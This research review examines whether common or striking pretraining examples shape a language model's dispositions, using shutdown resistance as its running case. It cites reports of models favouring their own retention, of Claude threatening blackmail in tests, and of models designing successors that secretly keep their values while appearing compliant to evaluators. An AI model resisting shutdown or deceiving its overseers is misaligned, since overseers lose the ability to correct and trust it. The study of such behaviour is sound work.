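# Frequency and salience in pretraining data: which examples shape a language model's dispositions

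## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. From this writing, the model learns grammar, facts about the world, and habits of behavior, such as how readily it admits ignorance or how it responds when told it will be switched off. How those habits depend on the training text is an open research question. The model might follow whatever is common in the text, or a few unusual documents might have a disproportionate influence because they are startling, are repeated many times, or come late in training.

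Shutdown gives the question a concrete form. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same decision to the same model twice. In one version the model plays the system that an organisation currently runs, and a newer candidate has scored slightly better on average over a handful of standard tests. Should the organisation switch? In the other version the scores are identical, but the model plays the candidate. A model that went by the scores alone would give the same answer both times. Some models instead recommend staying put when they are the incumbent, citing switching costs or operational risk, and then treat those same costs as negligible when they are the newcomer. Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation: a tendency to resist shutdown or modification even where that conflicts with the assigned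 objective. (The "self" here is only the system's role in the scenario. They make no claim about consciousness.)

A program may have learned such a habit from science fiction, which is in the training data and often features machines that refuse to be switched off. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar explanation after tests in which Claude threatened to blackmail engineers. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That may well be right, but it fits two different accounts. Perhaps most text about machines facing shutdown shows them resisting, and the model reproduces the usual pattern. Or perhaps most of it shows them complying uneventfully, and a few striking stories had an outsized influence. The remedy depends on which account is right, because a developer would have to shift the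 overall balance of training text on the subject if frequency is the cause, but might only need to find and counter a few documents if the striking stories are.

### From raw text to an assistant

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) gives the example of "This is preposterous!", which might become six tokens, with "preposterous" split into three and the exclamation mark on its own. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) to make the token that actually follows a little more probable. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. To generate text, the model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.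 Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage, which one of the ways to measure conduct relies on.

Developers apply this procedure in stages. During *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Trillions of tokens are now common, according to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). *Midtraining* is a shorter stage at the end of pretraining that uses selected data. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes, but the data usually include more code, mathematics and question-and-answer text, and the learning rate usually changes too. In the version that *ReMiT* (2026) describes, the learning rate falls from a plateau to nearly zero. In *Alignment Pretraining*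 (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues instead refreshed the learning rate at the start of midtraining. They pretrained their models on 500 billion tokens and midtrained them on 50 billion.

*Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, on pairs of answers with the better one marked, or with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

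A *base model* is a model before post-training, and it continues whatever document it is given. If the document introduces an AI assistant in a difficult situation, the model writes what such an assistant would plausibly do next, judging by the text it has learned from. Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for the distribution of good and bad behavior that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. Post-training may not completely override this prior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that where safety training has gaps, the finished assistant falls back on expectations from pretraining and continues a test scenario as though it were the start of a dramatic story about an AI. If this is right, old science fiction in the pretraining data affects the assistants people use as well as base models.

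### Facts, passages and dispositions

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. Psychologists of AI often use "propensity" to mean much the same thing. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a propensity, which is what a system tends to do, from a capability, which is what it can do.

A model might acquire facts, memorized passages and dispositions from its training text. It has learned a fact if it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and it has memorized a passage if it reproduces a company's code of conduct word for word. It has a disposition if it recommends its own retention regardless of the company, the scores or the wording of the question. A model can have one of these without the others. Kutasov and colleagues, who trained models on documents about the constitution that sets out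 how Claude should behave, warn that a model might recite the constitution perfectly without internalizing it. A model could also follow a rule that it cannot quote.

The distinction matters because facts and passages are easier to check than dispositions. "Paris" is right or wrong, and a program can compare a recited passage with the original character by character. A disposition is a probability of behaving in a certain way, which varies with the situation, and no document in the training data has to state it. A finding about how many repetitions it takes to learn a capital city or memorize a page is therefore at best a hint about how a model comes to resist shutdown.

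The definition also requires generality. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, treat a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of a model's output from its input, and look for rules that carry over from one context to another. One alarming transcript isn't enough to establish such a rule. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, attribute a model's resistance in a much-discussed shutdown test to unclear instructions about which task took priority, an explanation that doesn't depend on self-preservation or on training on stories about robots.

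### How to measure a disposition

In the simplest test, the model chooses between two actions. One question from Tice and colleagues asks the model to design its own successor. It can give the successor the goals in the official specification, or make the successor loyal to the model's present values while appearing compliant to evaluators. The score is the share of questions on which the model selects the misaligned action. Since a model may favour whichever answer comes first or react to trivial changes in wording, each question is written in four wordings, each with the answers in both orders, for a total of eight forms.

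Such a test cannot record indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and many chose those options often enough to suggest that forced choices create the appearance of preferences where there are few or none. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), adds that a single overall rate depends on which situations the test includes, and that a poor score may reflect inability instead of inclination. A model that selects sabotage as an answer also may not carry it out over a long task with real tools, a limitation that Tice and colleagues acknowledge in their own questions.

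Free answers are closer to ordinary use. The model writes a response in its own words, and a second model, the judge, scores it against a written description of the behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, test for several behaviours, including resisting shutdown. Their judge gives each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it shows the behaviour, and they average the scores over many prompts. Bloom, a testing tool from Anthropic, instead reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. The judge's scores can be unreliable. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges and found that they disagreed with one another, and with their own scores when an answer was translated or paraphrased.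 The judges were more consistent on overt violence than on questionable financial advice. Polite reluctance to be replaced seems to me to be one of the harder cases.

Log-probability comparison does without a written answer altogether. The experimenter prepares one reply that shows the behaviour, $y^+$, and a neutral one, $y^-$, and computes how much more probable the model makes the former after a prompt $x$:

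$$\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Ye and colleagues average this difference over their prompts. The measure works on base models, which may not answer questions in any orderly way, and it can detect shifts too small to change what the model actually writes. But it favours short replies, because each extra token multiplies the total probability by another number below one. For example, a four-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.063, while an eight-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.6 has a total of only about 0.017, even though its tokens are individually more likely. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes corrections for length and for phrases that are likely whatever the question. It also shows that such choices can greatly affect the results, since two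 reasonable-looking set-ups ranked the same six base models in largely opposite orders.

### Three meanings of "frequent"

Suppose a corpus contains one million documents, of which 1,000 are about an AI facing shutdown. The AI resists in 700 of those 1,000.

The *count* of resistance is 700, the number of examples that show it. Its *share* is that number divided by the size of the whole corpus, or 0.07%. Its *conditional frequency* is how often it occurs among examples with the same context, here the stories in which an AI faces shutdown, and that is 70%. So a behaviour can be rare in the corpus and still be the most common one in its context. The low share is therefore not evidence that a model which resists shutdown has fixed on a few odd stories, because the other 999,000 documents contain little information about what an AI does when it faces shutdown.

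The three quantities can move separately, as a few changes to the same corpus show.

| Corpus | Count | Share | Conditional frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 700 | 0.07% | 70% |
| With another million documents on unrelated subjects | 700 | 0.035% | 70% |
| With another 1,000 stories in which the AI complies | 700 | 0.07% | 35% |
| With every document included ten times | 7,000 | 0.07% | 70% |

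Conditional frequency is the most natural of the three for a disposition, but also the hardest to define, because someone has to decide what counts as the context. If 20,000 documents in the corpus mention AI, resistance appears in 3.5% of them. If the context is any character who faces death or dismissal, it also includes prisoners, soldiers and sacked employees, most of whom presumably resist. Nobody can tell from the corpus which of these groupings a model uses. Documents are also a rough unit, because models learn from tokens, and one novel about a murderous computer contains as many tokens as a great many short news items.

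### Four kinds of salience

*Salience* means any property other than frequency that gives an example a larger than average effect on the model. Four candidate properties recur in the research, and they differ enough that evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A token's surprise can be measured exactly by its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it before learning from it. A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Rare words tend to be surprising, but so is a common word in an odd place. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that surprisal follows word frequency less closely in larger models, and that during training the relationship peaks early and then weakens. The less dramatic ending of a story can also be the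 more surprising one. If a model has already learned the 70% pattern from the invented corpus, and we treat the ending of each story as a single prediction, the machine's resistance carries about 0.5 bits and its compliance about 1.7.

Vividness means the emotion, concrete detail and high stakes that people usually have in mind when they say a story left a mark. It has no agreed formula, so human readers or another model have to rate it. People remember vivid stories well, but whether vividness has a similar effect on a language model during training needs to be tested.

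Repetition here means repetition within a short span of training. Fifty copies of a story add the same amount to the count whether they appear together or are scattered across pretraining. The salience question is whether bunching them changes their effect on the model. Lateness means how far into training a document appears. A document in midtraining has less text after it to weaken its effect, but the learning rate may also be low by then, which makes each adjustment small.

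In the invented corpus, the effects of frequency and vividness would be impossible to tell apart. Most of the machines resist, and the resisting machines are probably the exciting ones, so both accounts predict a model that resists. The predictions differ only when the more common behavior is the less vivid one, for example if 700 machines complied in flat technical prose and 300 fought back in thrillers. A model that then resisted in about 30% of cases would be following conditional frequency, while a rate of 60% would need another explanation, possibly vividness.

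Real corpora are seldom arranged so conveniently, and researchers have studied the problem in several ways. They can use the mathematics of training to predict what a model would do if it fitted its data perfectly, and how strongly a surprising example changes it during training. They can also compare how often something occurs in the training text with what the model has learned. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) does this for facts such as the capital of France, but such a correlation cannot by itself establish a cause. Memorization studies measure how many copies of a passage the training data must contain before a model can reproduce it, and how other text dilutes the effect. Influence estimates start from an output and identify the training documents that probably contributed to it. The most direct evidence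 comes from experiments in which researchers add, remove or reorder documents and train a model on the result, sometimes planting a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. These experiments can establish causes, but training a model from scratch is expensive, so many of them use models far smaller than those the public uses.

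## What the training objective predicts

Some predictions about frequency and salience can be derived without experiment from the quantity that training minimises, the *cross-entropy loss*. This is the average surprisal of the tokens in the training data, where a token to which the model assigns probability $q$ has surprisal $-\log q$. No model can reduce the average to zero, because the same words often have several continuations. For example, "She is excellent at her role as a" might continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother" (Thrampoulidis, 2024, *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*).

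### The loss is lowest at the conditional frequency

Take the invented corpus again, with its 1,000 stories about an AI facing shutdown, 700 of which end in resistance. Treat each ending as a single token, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to resistance. The average loss over these stories is

$$L(q) = -0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q).$$

The slope of the loss is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q = 0.7$, where the loss is lowest. In bits, the loss is 0.88 at $q = 0.7$, 1.00 at $q = 0.5$ and 1.10 at $q = 0.9$. A model that always gave the more common ending a probability well above 0.7 would therefore do worse than one that matched the true proportions.

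The same holds for any number of tokens and contexts. Thrampoulidis splits the loss into two parts,

$$\text{loss} = H(\hat p) + \mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, q),$$

where $\hat p$ stands for the conditional frequencies in the data and $q$ for the model's probabilities. The first part, the entropy, is the unpredictability left in the text for a reader who knows all the frequencies, and training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between model and data. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the conditional frequencies in every context.

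Each context's loss is weighted by its share of the data. That weight multiplies the loss on both endings equally, so it doesn't change which value of $q$ minimizes the total. The best value of $q$ is 0.7 whether shutdown stories make up 0.1% of the corpus or 10%. Share matters only when contexts compete for the model's capacity or for training time.

Chen (2026), in *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, tested the prediction by training a 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems under two incompatible answer conventions. With equal amounts of each, the theory puts the second convention at 50% of the correct answers, and the measured figure was 45.3%. With twice as much of the first convention, the theory gives 33.3% and the measurement 31.2%. Both results fall a little short, possibly because the model already leaned towards the first convention from pretraining.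 (Chen found that it drifted that way on problems it could solve only some of the time.)

A probability of 0.7 also need not produce resistance 70% of the time, because a program that always picks the most probable token would produce it 100% of the time. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, derive another kind of amplification for transformers, the usual design of language model. When a transformer recommends products, the mechanism that weighs a user's past choices can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in what the user sees. So a strong habit in a finished assistant doesn't show that the corpus was equally lopsided.

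### Capacity, time and context

The result describes a perfect fit, which no large model reaches. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) proves that a model with $k$ parameters and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens can exactly match the next-token distributions of at most $k/(\omega-1)$ contexts. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 70,000 contexts, far fewer than a corpus of trillions of tokens contains. Real text is regular enough that a model can approximate many more, but only by handling similar contexts in similar ways. The model may then treat a rare context like the more common ones it resembles. For example, what an AI does at shutdown may partly reflect what human characters do when they face death.

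Thrampoulidis points out that a model with finite parameters cannot give any token a probability of exactly zero, so even behavior that never occurs in the data keeps some probability.

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) analyses a simplified model and finds that a context with $k$ possible continuations initially takes $k$ times as long to learn as a context with one. Language models may therefore learn plain facts faster than contexts that leave room for choice, which are the ones that matter for dispositions.

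Real models move towards conditional frequencies as they train, at least when predicting single words. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined 1,418 snapshots of models during training. Early on, the models' predictions correlated best with how common each word was overall. Later they correlated best with how often each word followed the preceding word, then the preceding two, and so on up to four. These frequencies, together with the similarity in meaning between a word and its surroundings, explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. This is strong evidence for frequency as a first approximation, but a window of five words is too short to contain a plot or show a disposition.

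The last assumption is that the model can tell contexts apart. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 shutdown stories are thrillers, with resistance in 540, and 400 are technical reports, with resistance in 160, so the total is still 700. A model that cannot distinguish the two genres minimizes its loss by predicting resistance 70% of the time in both, while one that can should predict 90% for thrillers and 40% for reports. Distinguishing them lowers the average loss from 0.88 to 0.67 bits, so training pushes the model to learn the difference.

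*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calculates the same kind of gain for a hidden property, whether a text is truthful. In its set-up, a truthful text contains the right answer and an untruthful one contains an answer chosen at random. With four possible answers and 80% of texts truthful, the formulas give a minimum loss of 0.85 bits for a model that cannot detect whether a text is truthful and 0.40 bits for one that can.

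The same model might resist shutdown in 40% of its responses to a prompt written like an engineering memo and 90% of its responses to one written like a thriller. An experimenter who had found resistance in 70% of the shutdown examples in the corpus might then wrongly conclude that frequency in the training data doesn't predict the model's behavior.

### Why a surprising example moves the model more

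The minimum describes where training would end up. The *gradient*, the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the model, gives the size of each step on the way there. Before it produces probabilities, a model gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a formula called softmax converts the scores:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the next token in the text is $y$, the loss is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The slope of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the first term contributes $-1$ for the observed token and nothing for the others. Hence

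$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other. The gradient on the scores is the predicted probability minus the observed outcome. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) carries this one layer further back, where the same difference, multiplied by the model's internal representation of the context, gives the gradient on the output weights.

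The push on the observed token's score is 0.99 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.01, and 0.1 if it gave 0.9. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training adjusts their scores directly with a learning rate of 0.5. One exposure then raises the observed token's probability from 1% to about 2.6%, or from 90% to about 90.9%.

Beyond a certain point, however, extra surprise adds almost nothing to the push. A token with a probability of one in a million has three times the surprisal of a token at 1%, but its push is 0.999999 instead of 0.99. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) treats prediction as reinforcement learning, in which the reward for the observed token is proportional to $1/p_y$ and so grows without limit as $p_y$ shrinks. The push on the score still stays below 1, because the model would choose that token only a fraction $p_y$ of the time and the two factors cancel.

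A larger push per exposure doesn't give the rarer ending a lasting advantage. If a model already gives resistance a probability of 0.7, each resisting story pushes it towards resistance by 0.3, and each complying story pushes it towards compliance by 0.7. In a hundred typical stories, 70 end in resistance and 30 in compliance, so the pushes total $70 \times 0.3 = 21$ towards resistance and $30 \times 0.7 = 21$ towards compliance. The larger pushes from the rarer ending offset its lower frequency and keep the model at the conditional frequency. Surprise can still matter when training stops before the pushes balance, or when an example affects contexts other than its own.

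A decomposition by Ren and Sutherland, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses to study models that refuse too much, covers this second case. After one training step on context $x$ with outcome $y$, the log-probabilities in another context $x'$ change by approximately

$$-r \, A(x') \, K(x',x) \, G(x,y).$$

Here $r$ is the learning rate, $G$ is the difference between prediction and outcome, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. $K$ measures how much the two contexts depend on the same parameters in the same way. If $K$ is close to zero, even a very surprising story has little effect on how the model answers an ordinary question about its replacement.

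Vividness is not one of these terms, so a vivid story could have an unusual effect only through one of them, for instance because its wording is improbable or because it overlaps with many other contexts. The improbable part may also be short. Once a story contains the word "refused", the following sentences about locked doors and severed cables are fairly predictable, so they produce fairly small updates.

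### How much weight late examples have

To isolate the effect of order, reduce the model to one parameter $\theta$. Let example $t$ have a preferred value $x_t$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}c(\theta - x_t)^2$, where the curvature $c$ determines how steeply the loss rises as $\theta$ moves away. The gradient is $c(\theta - x_t)$, so a step with learning rate $r(t)$ changes the parameter to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - r(t)c)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + r(t)c\,x_t.$$

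Each step keeps a fraction $1 - r(t)c$ of the old value and mixes in the new example. Every later step shrinks that example's contribution again, so after $T$ steps its weight in the final parameter is

$$w_t = r(t)c \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} (1 - r(s)c).$$

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) derives this formula as part of a method for deciding where in training to put the best data.

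Suppose first that $r(t)c = 1/t$. The product becomes

$$\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{t+1}{t+2}\cdots\frac{T-1}{T} = \frac{t}{T},$$

and multiplying by $1/t$ leaves $w_t = 1/T$. Every example counts equally, the final parameter is the plain average of the preferred values, and pure frequency holds whatever the order.

If $r(t)c$ stays at 0.01 for 10,000 steps, the last 100 examples together have a weight of $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, although they are only 1% of the data. The first 5,000 have almost none. A few documents at the end could then outweigh thousands of earlier ones, even if they are no more surprising or vivid.

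Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which reduces the advantage of appearing late because the factor $r(t)c$ is smaller for the last examples. If $r(t)c$ falls linearly from 0.01 to zero over the same 10,000 steps, the last 100 examples have about 0.5% of the weight, half of what they would have under equal weighting. The heaviest examples come roughly 1,000 steps before the end, and the last 2,000 steps together still carry about 86% of the weight.

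The curvature matters as much as the schedule. In a direction where $r(t)c$ is a constant 0.0001, the last 100 of 10,000 examples together have a weight of about 1%, and the parameter's starting value retains a weight of 37%. A real model has billions of parameters and many different curvatures, so late text could overwrite some of what it has learned and barely change the rest.

Most developers train with AdamW, which rescales the gradients and shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay). *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives the same product formula for AdamW, with the weight decay setting replacing the curvature and AdamW's updates replacing the preferred values. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) gives the simpler version for a constant learning rate, in which an update's contribution fades exponentially with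 age. The formula is only a guide, because each update depends on the parameters at the time, and therefore on all the earlier data.

This dependence also lets early examples lose influence in a way that the weights don't reflect. An early update suited its batch of text at the time, but the rest of the model has changed since then, and the same adjustment may no longer help. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness call this minimiser drift. Their formula for how well a finished model retains each batch therefore includes a correction that favors later stages of training.

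For a model with many parameters, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, replace each factor $1 - r(s)c$ with a matrix that contains the curvatures in all directions. Later text then reduces an early document's influence mainly when it resembles that document. In their example, a passage on quantum computing loses more influence if many similar passages follow than if few do. By the same reasoning, an old story about a rebellious computer would lose influence faster if it were followed by a large amount of writing about AI than by the same amount of writing about gardening.

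Two theoretical results extend the argument to whole bodies of data. Chen shows that when two sources alternate in blocks, the effect of order is at most proportional to the block length times the greatest weight the schedule gives any one moment. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) examines when in training to use a limited supply of selected data. In its simplified model, the very end is best if the learning rate is constant, but starting to mix the data in earlier can be better if the rate falls steeply enough. Experiments on language models showed the same reversal.

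### Training as inference about the speaker

The arguments so far concern tokens and parameters, whereas a disposition belongs to a character that can turn up in many situations. A Bayesian reading of training connects the two. Suppose the model has learned that text comes from different kinds of speaker, such as nurses, novelists, obedient robots and treacherous ones. The probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is then

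$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h),$$

where $h$ runs over the kinds of speaker. $P(h \mid x)$ combines how common a speaker is in the training text with how likely that speaker is to produce the prompt. If 20% of AI characters are treacherous, the odds of treachery start at 1 to 4. A prompt that is ten times as likely in stories about treacherous AIs changes them to 10 to 4, or about 71%. A minority character can thus dominate certain prompts without any single document having had extra weight in training.

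On this reading, one document can affect behavior in situations unrelated to its subject. A story that makes treacherous AIs more probable in general also changes what the model predicts an AI will do with a bank account or a medical record. The alignment prior that Tice and colleagues describe is one part of this distribution.

Each training document multiplies the odds of one hypothesis over another by the document's probability under the first divided by its probability under the second. A document that is equally probable under both leaves the odds unchanged. This limits how much stories of good conduct can shift the odds. An honest AI would let its operators switch it off, but so might a deceptive one waiting for a better moment, so a thousand stories of an AI accepting shutdown may do little to separate the two hypotheses.

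Stories in which the AI passes up real opportunities are more informative. If a deceptive AI had a 1% chance of seizing each opportunity, it would have about a 0.7% chance of passing up 500 in a row. But if it would act only in circumstances that no document describes, these stories are not evidence against the AI being deceptive, however many there are.

On the Bayesian reading, the number of examples also matters, because the model's estimate gets closer to the conditional frequency as that number grows. Suppose the model starts with a prior equivalent to ten stories, five of which end in resistance. After ten real stories, seven of which end in resistance, its estimate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. After 1,000 real stories, 700 of which end in resistance, it is 705 out of 1,010, or 69.8%.

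The main objection is that gradient descent on finite data is not exact Bayesian updating. If documents are independent given the hypothesis, an exact Bayesian would reach the same conclusion from them in any order, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect a product. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate can give 63% of the weight to the last 1% of the data. Wang and colleagues note that order stops mattering for well-behaved losses trained to convergence, but large language models often see each document once and stop training well before convergence. Training also produces one setting of the parameters, whereas a Bayesian would keep a weighted collection of hypotheses, and the network may not represent "treacherous AI" as a single hypothesis. The Bayesian account is therefore more trustworthy for the broad composition of a corpus than for a handful of documents near the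 end.

### Predictions that experiments can separate

The table applies each candidate explanation to the invented corpus of one million documents. "Resistance" means how often the trained model resists shutdown when a prompt resembles the 1,000 stories.

| Explanation | Prediction | Observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Count | More resisting stories produce more resistance, whatever else is in the corpus. | Resistance stays the same after developers add a million unrelated documents, and also after they add 1,000 complying stories. |
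| Share | Resistance depends on how much of the whole corpus shows it. | Resistance falls after developers add a million unrelated documents. |
| Conditional frequency | Resistance settles near 70%. | Resistance falls to about 35% after developers add 1,000 complying stories, but unrelated documents have no effect. |
| Surprise | A story has more effect if the model gave its ending a low probability. The excess disappears as the model learns to predict the ending. | The same story, at the same learning rate, changes a model that had learned to predict compliance more than one that had learned to predict resistance. |
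| Lateness | Stories near the end have more effect at a constant learning rate, and lose much or all of that advantage if the rate falls to zero. | Resistance changes when developers move the same stories to a different point in training, and the size of the change depends on the learning rate schedule. |

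## Corpus counts compared with model behaviour

The most direct way to test these predictions is to count how often something appears in the training text and see whether the count predicts what the model does. Most developers keep their training text private, so many studies use OLMo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI releases with the training data and snapshots of each model during training.

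Early studies counted how often the terms in test questions appeared in the pretraining text. Razeghi and colleagues (2022) reported that models solve numerical problems better when the terms in them are common in that text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) reported that the popularity of a person or place predicts whether a model answers a question about them correctly. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kandpal's group also deleted every document in which the key terms of selected questions occurred together, 30% of the dataset, and trained a new model on the rest. Deleting that much text removes a great deal besides the facts in question.

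### How often a fact must appear

Merullo and colleagues looked inside the model as well as at its answers. A model represents each word internally as a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as a country and its capital, one simple formula converts the representation of almost any subject $s$ into the representation of the matching answer $o$:

$$o \approx Ws + b.$$

Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They then used the formula to edit the model's representation of a subject, for instance to make the model continue "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They measured how well the formula described the model by the share of edits that worked. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence, searching about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms.

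The success rate of the edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occurred together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject and 0.59 for that of the answer. The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the subject and answer pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo.

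In the OLMo models, the threshold number of mentions was the same after 41 billion training tokens as after two trillion. A relation's share of the text stays roughly constant during training while its count keeps growing, so a fixed threshold fits the count explanation better than the share explanation, at least for facts.

However, the threshold applies to the simple formula, and a model can know a fact without that formula. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo still named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, although only 44% of the edits worked. Merullo and colleagues also left out non-factual relations. They note that models associate pilots with men, but "pilot" doesn't lead to the word "man" in the way that "France" leads to "Paris". A tendency to resist shutdown has no single answer word either,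 so a threshold of a thousand mentions for a capital city can't be used to estimate how many stories about machines would produce that tendency.

### From common words to common answers

In earlier work, Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions of single words first track the frequency of individual words, then that of increasingly long sequences. This progression doesn't depend on the transformer design. They trained transformers and two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, and from step 80 onwards the predictions of all three correlated at 0.93 or more. As the predictions came to track the frequency of longer sequences, they tracked that of shorter ones less closely, and this decline was greater in larger models.

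*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar progression on questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Brazil has about fifteen times the area of France, but France appears 211.5 million times in the pretraining text and Brazil only 67.3 million. A model will answer France if it picks the more familiar name or if it always picks the first country in the question.

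Researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with varying numbers of sentences that stated correct comparisons. At each training snapshot, they asked the model which of two countries was larger, putting each question in both orders. They tried to predict its answers from three factors: which country the training text had mentioned more often so far, which came first in the question, and which was actually larger. If leaving out one factor made the predictions much worse, the model's answers tracked that factor at that stage.

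At first the models chose the more frequently mentioned country. This phase peaked at about step 200 and had faded by step 1,000, however many correct comparisons the data contained. What followed did depend on the comparisons:

| Share of correct comparisons in the data | What the model did after the frequency phase |
|---|---|
| None or 0.01% | Chose by position and never learned the task |
| 0.1% | Chose by position, then began to answer correctly from about step 2,500 |
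| 1% | Began to answer correctly within the first 1,000 steps, with no positional phase |

To test whether frequency caused the first phase, Chan and colleagues selected text that mentioned every country about equally often. The phase became much weaker, and it nearly vanished when they also evened out the comparison sentences. The models also learned the task sooner. However, frequency may not be the only cause, because selecting text this way also changes its subject matter. It might, for example, replace articles on American politics with articles on fruit in Madagascar.

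Larger models trained on ordinary text went through the same phases. When comparing countries by area, the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got beyond choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to compare areas after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. In the earliest public snapshot of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 versions of the tasks. These included eight of the nine versions that ask for the smaller item. The more famous name is usually wrong in those versions, so the model wasn't simply beginning to learn the right answers.

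A model therefore seems to rely on raw popularity until it has learned something better. A habit that researchers measure in a small or briefly trained model may reflect little more than which words are common, and may fade in a larger model. But some of the bias remained in Chan's small models, which late in training were still more accurate when the right answer was the country with more mentions.

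Context can also override the more common pattern. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examines the two senses of "may" and "must". For example, "Alex must be at school" can state an obligation or a conclusion about where Alex is. In the American English corpora the paper cites, "may" expresses possibility 83% of the time and permission or similar senses 17% of the time, while "must" expresses obligation 84% of the time and a conclusion 16%.

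Their method checks which sense of the word the model's internal representation is closer to. They tested it on the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another openly documented family of models, using sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles. With no preceding text, the method identified 99% of the "possibility" uses of "may" but only 27% of its other uses, and 98% of the "obligation" uses of "must" but only 19% of the "conclusion" uses. When an earlier sentence made the meaning clear, it identified at least 90% of each type of use.

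The test sentences can't explain the preference for obligation, because they contained more conclusions than obligations. But the corpus percentages come from general collections of English, not from Pythia's own training text, and RoBERTa, which predicts a word from the words on both sides of it, showed little of the bias. Conditional frequency explains the rest of the pattern well. If shutdown works the same way, a model could resist when the prompt contains few clues and comply when the prompt resembles text in which machines comply.

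### Political opinions in the text and in the model

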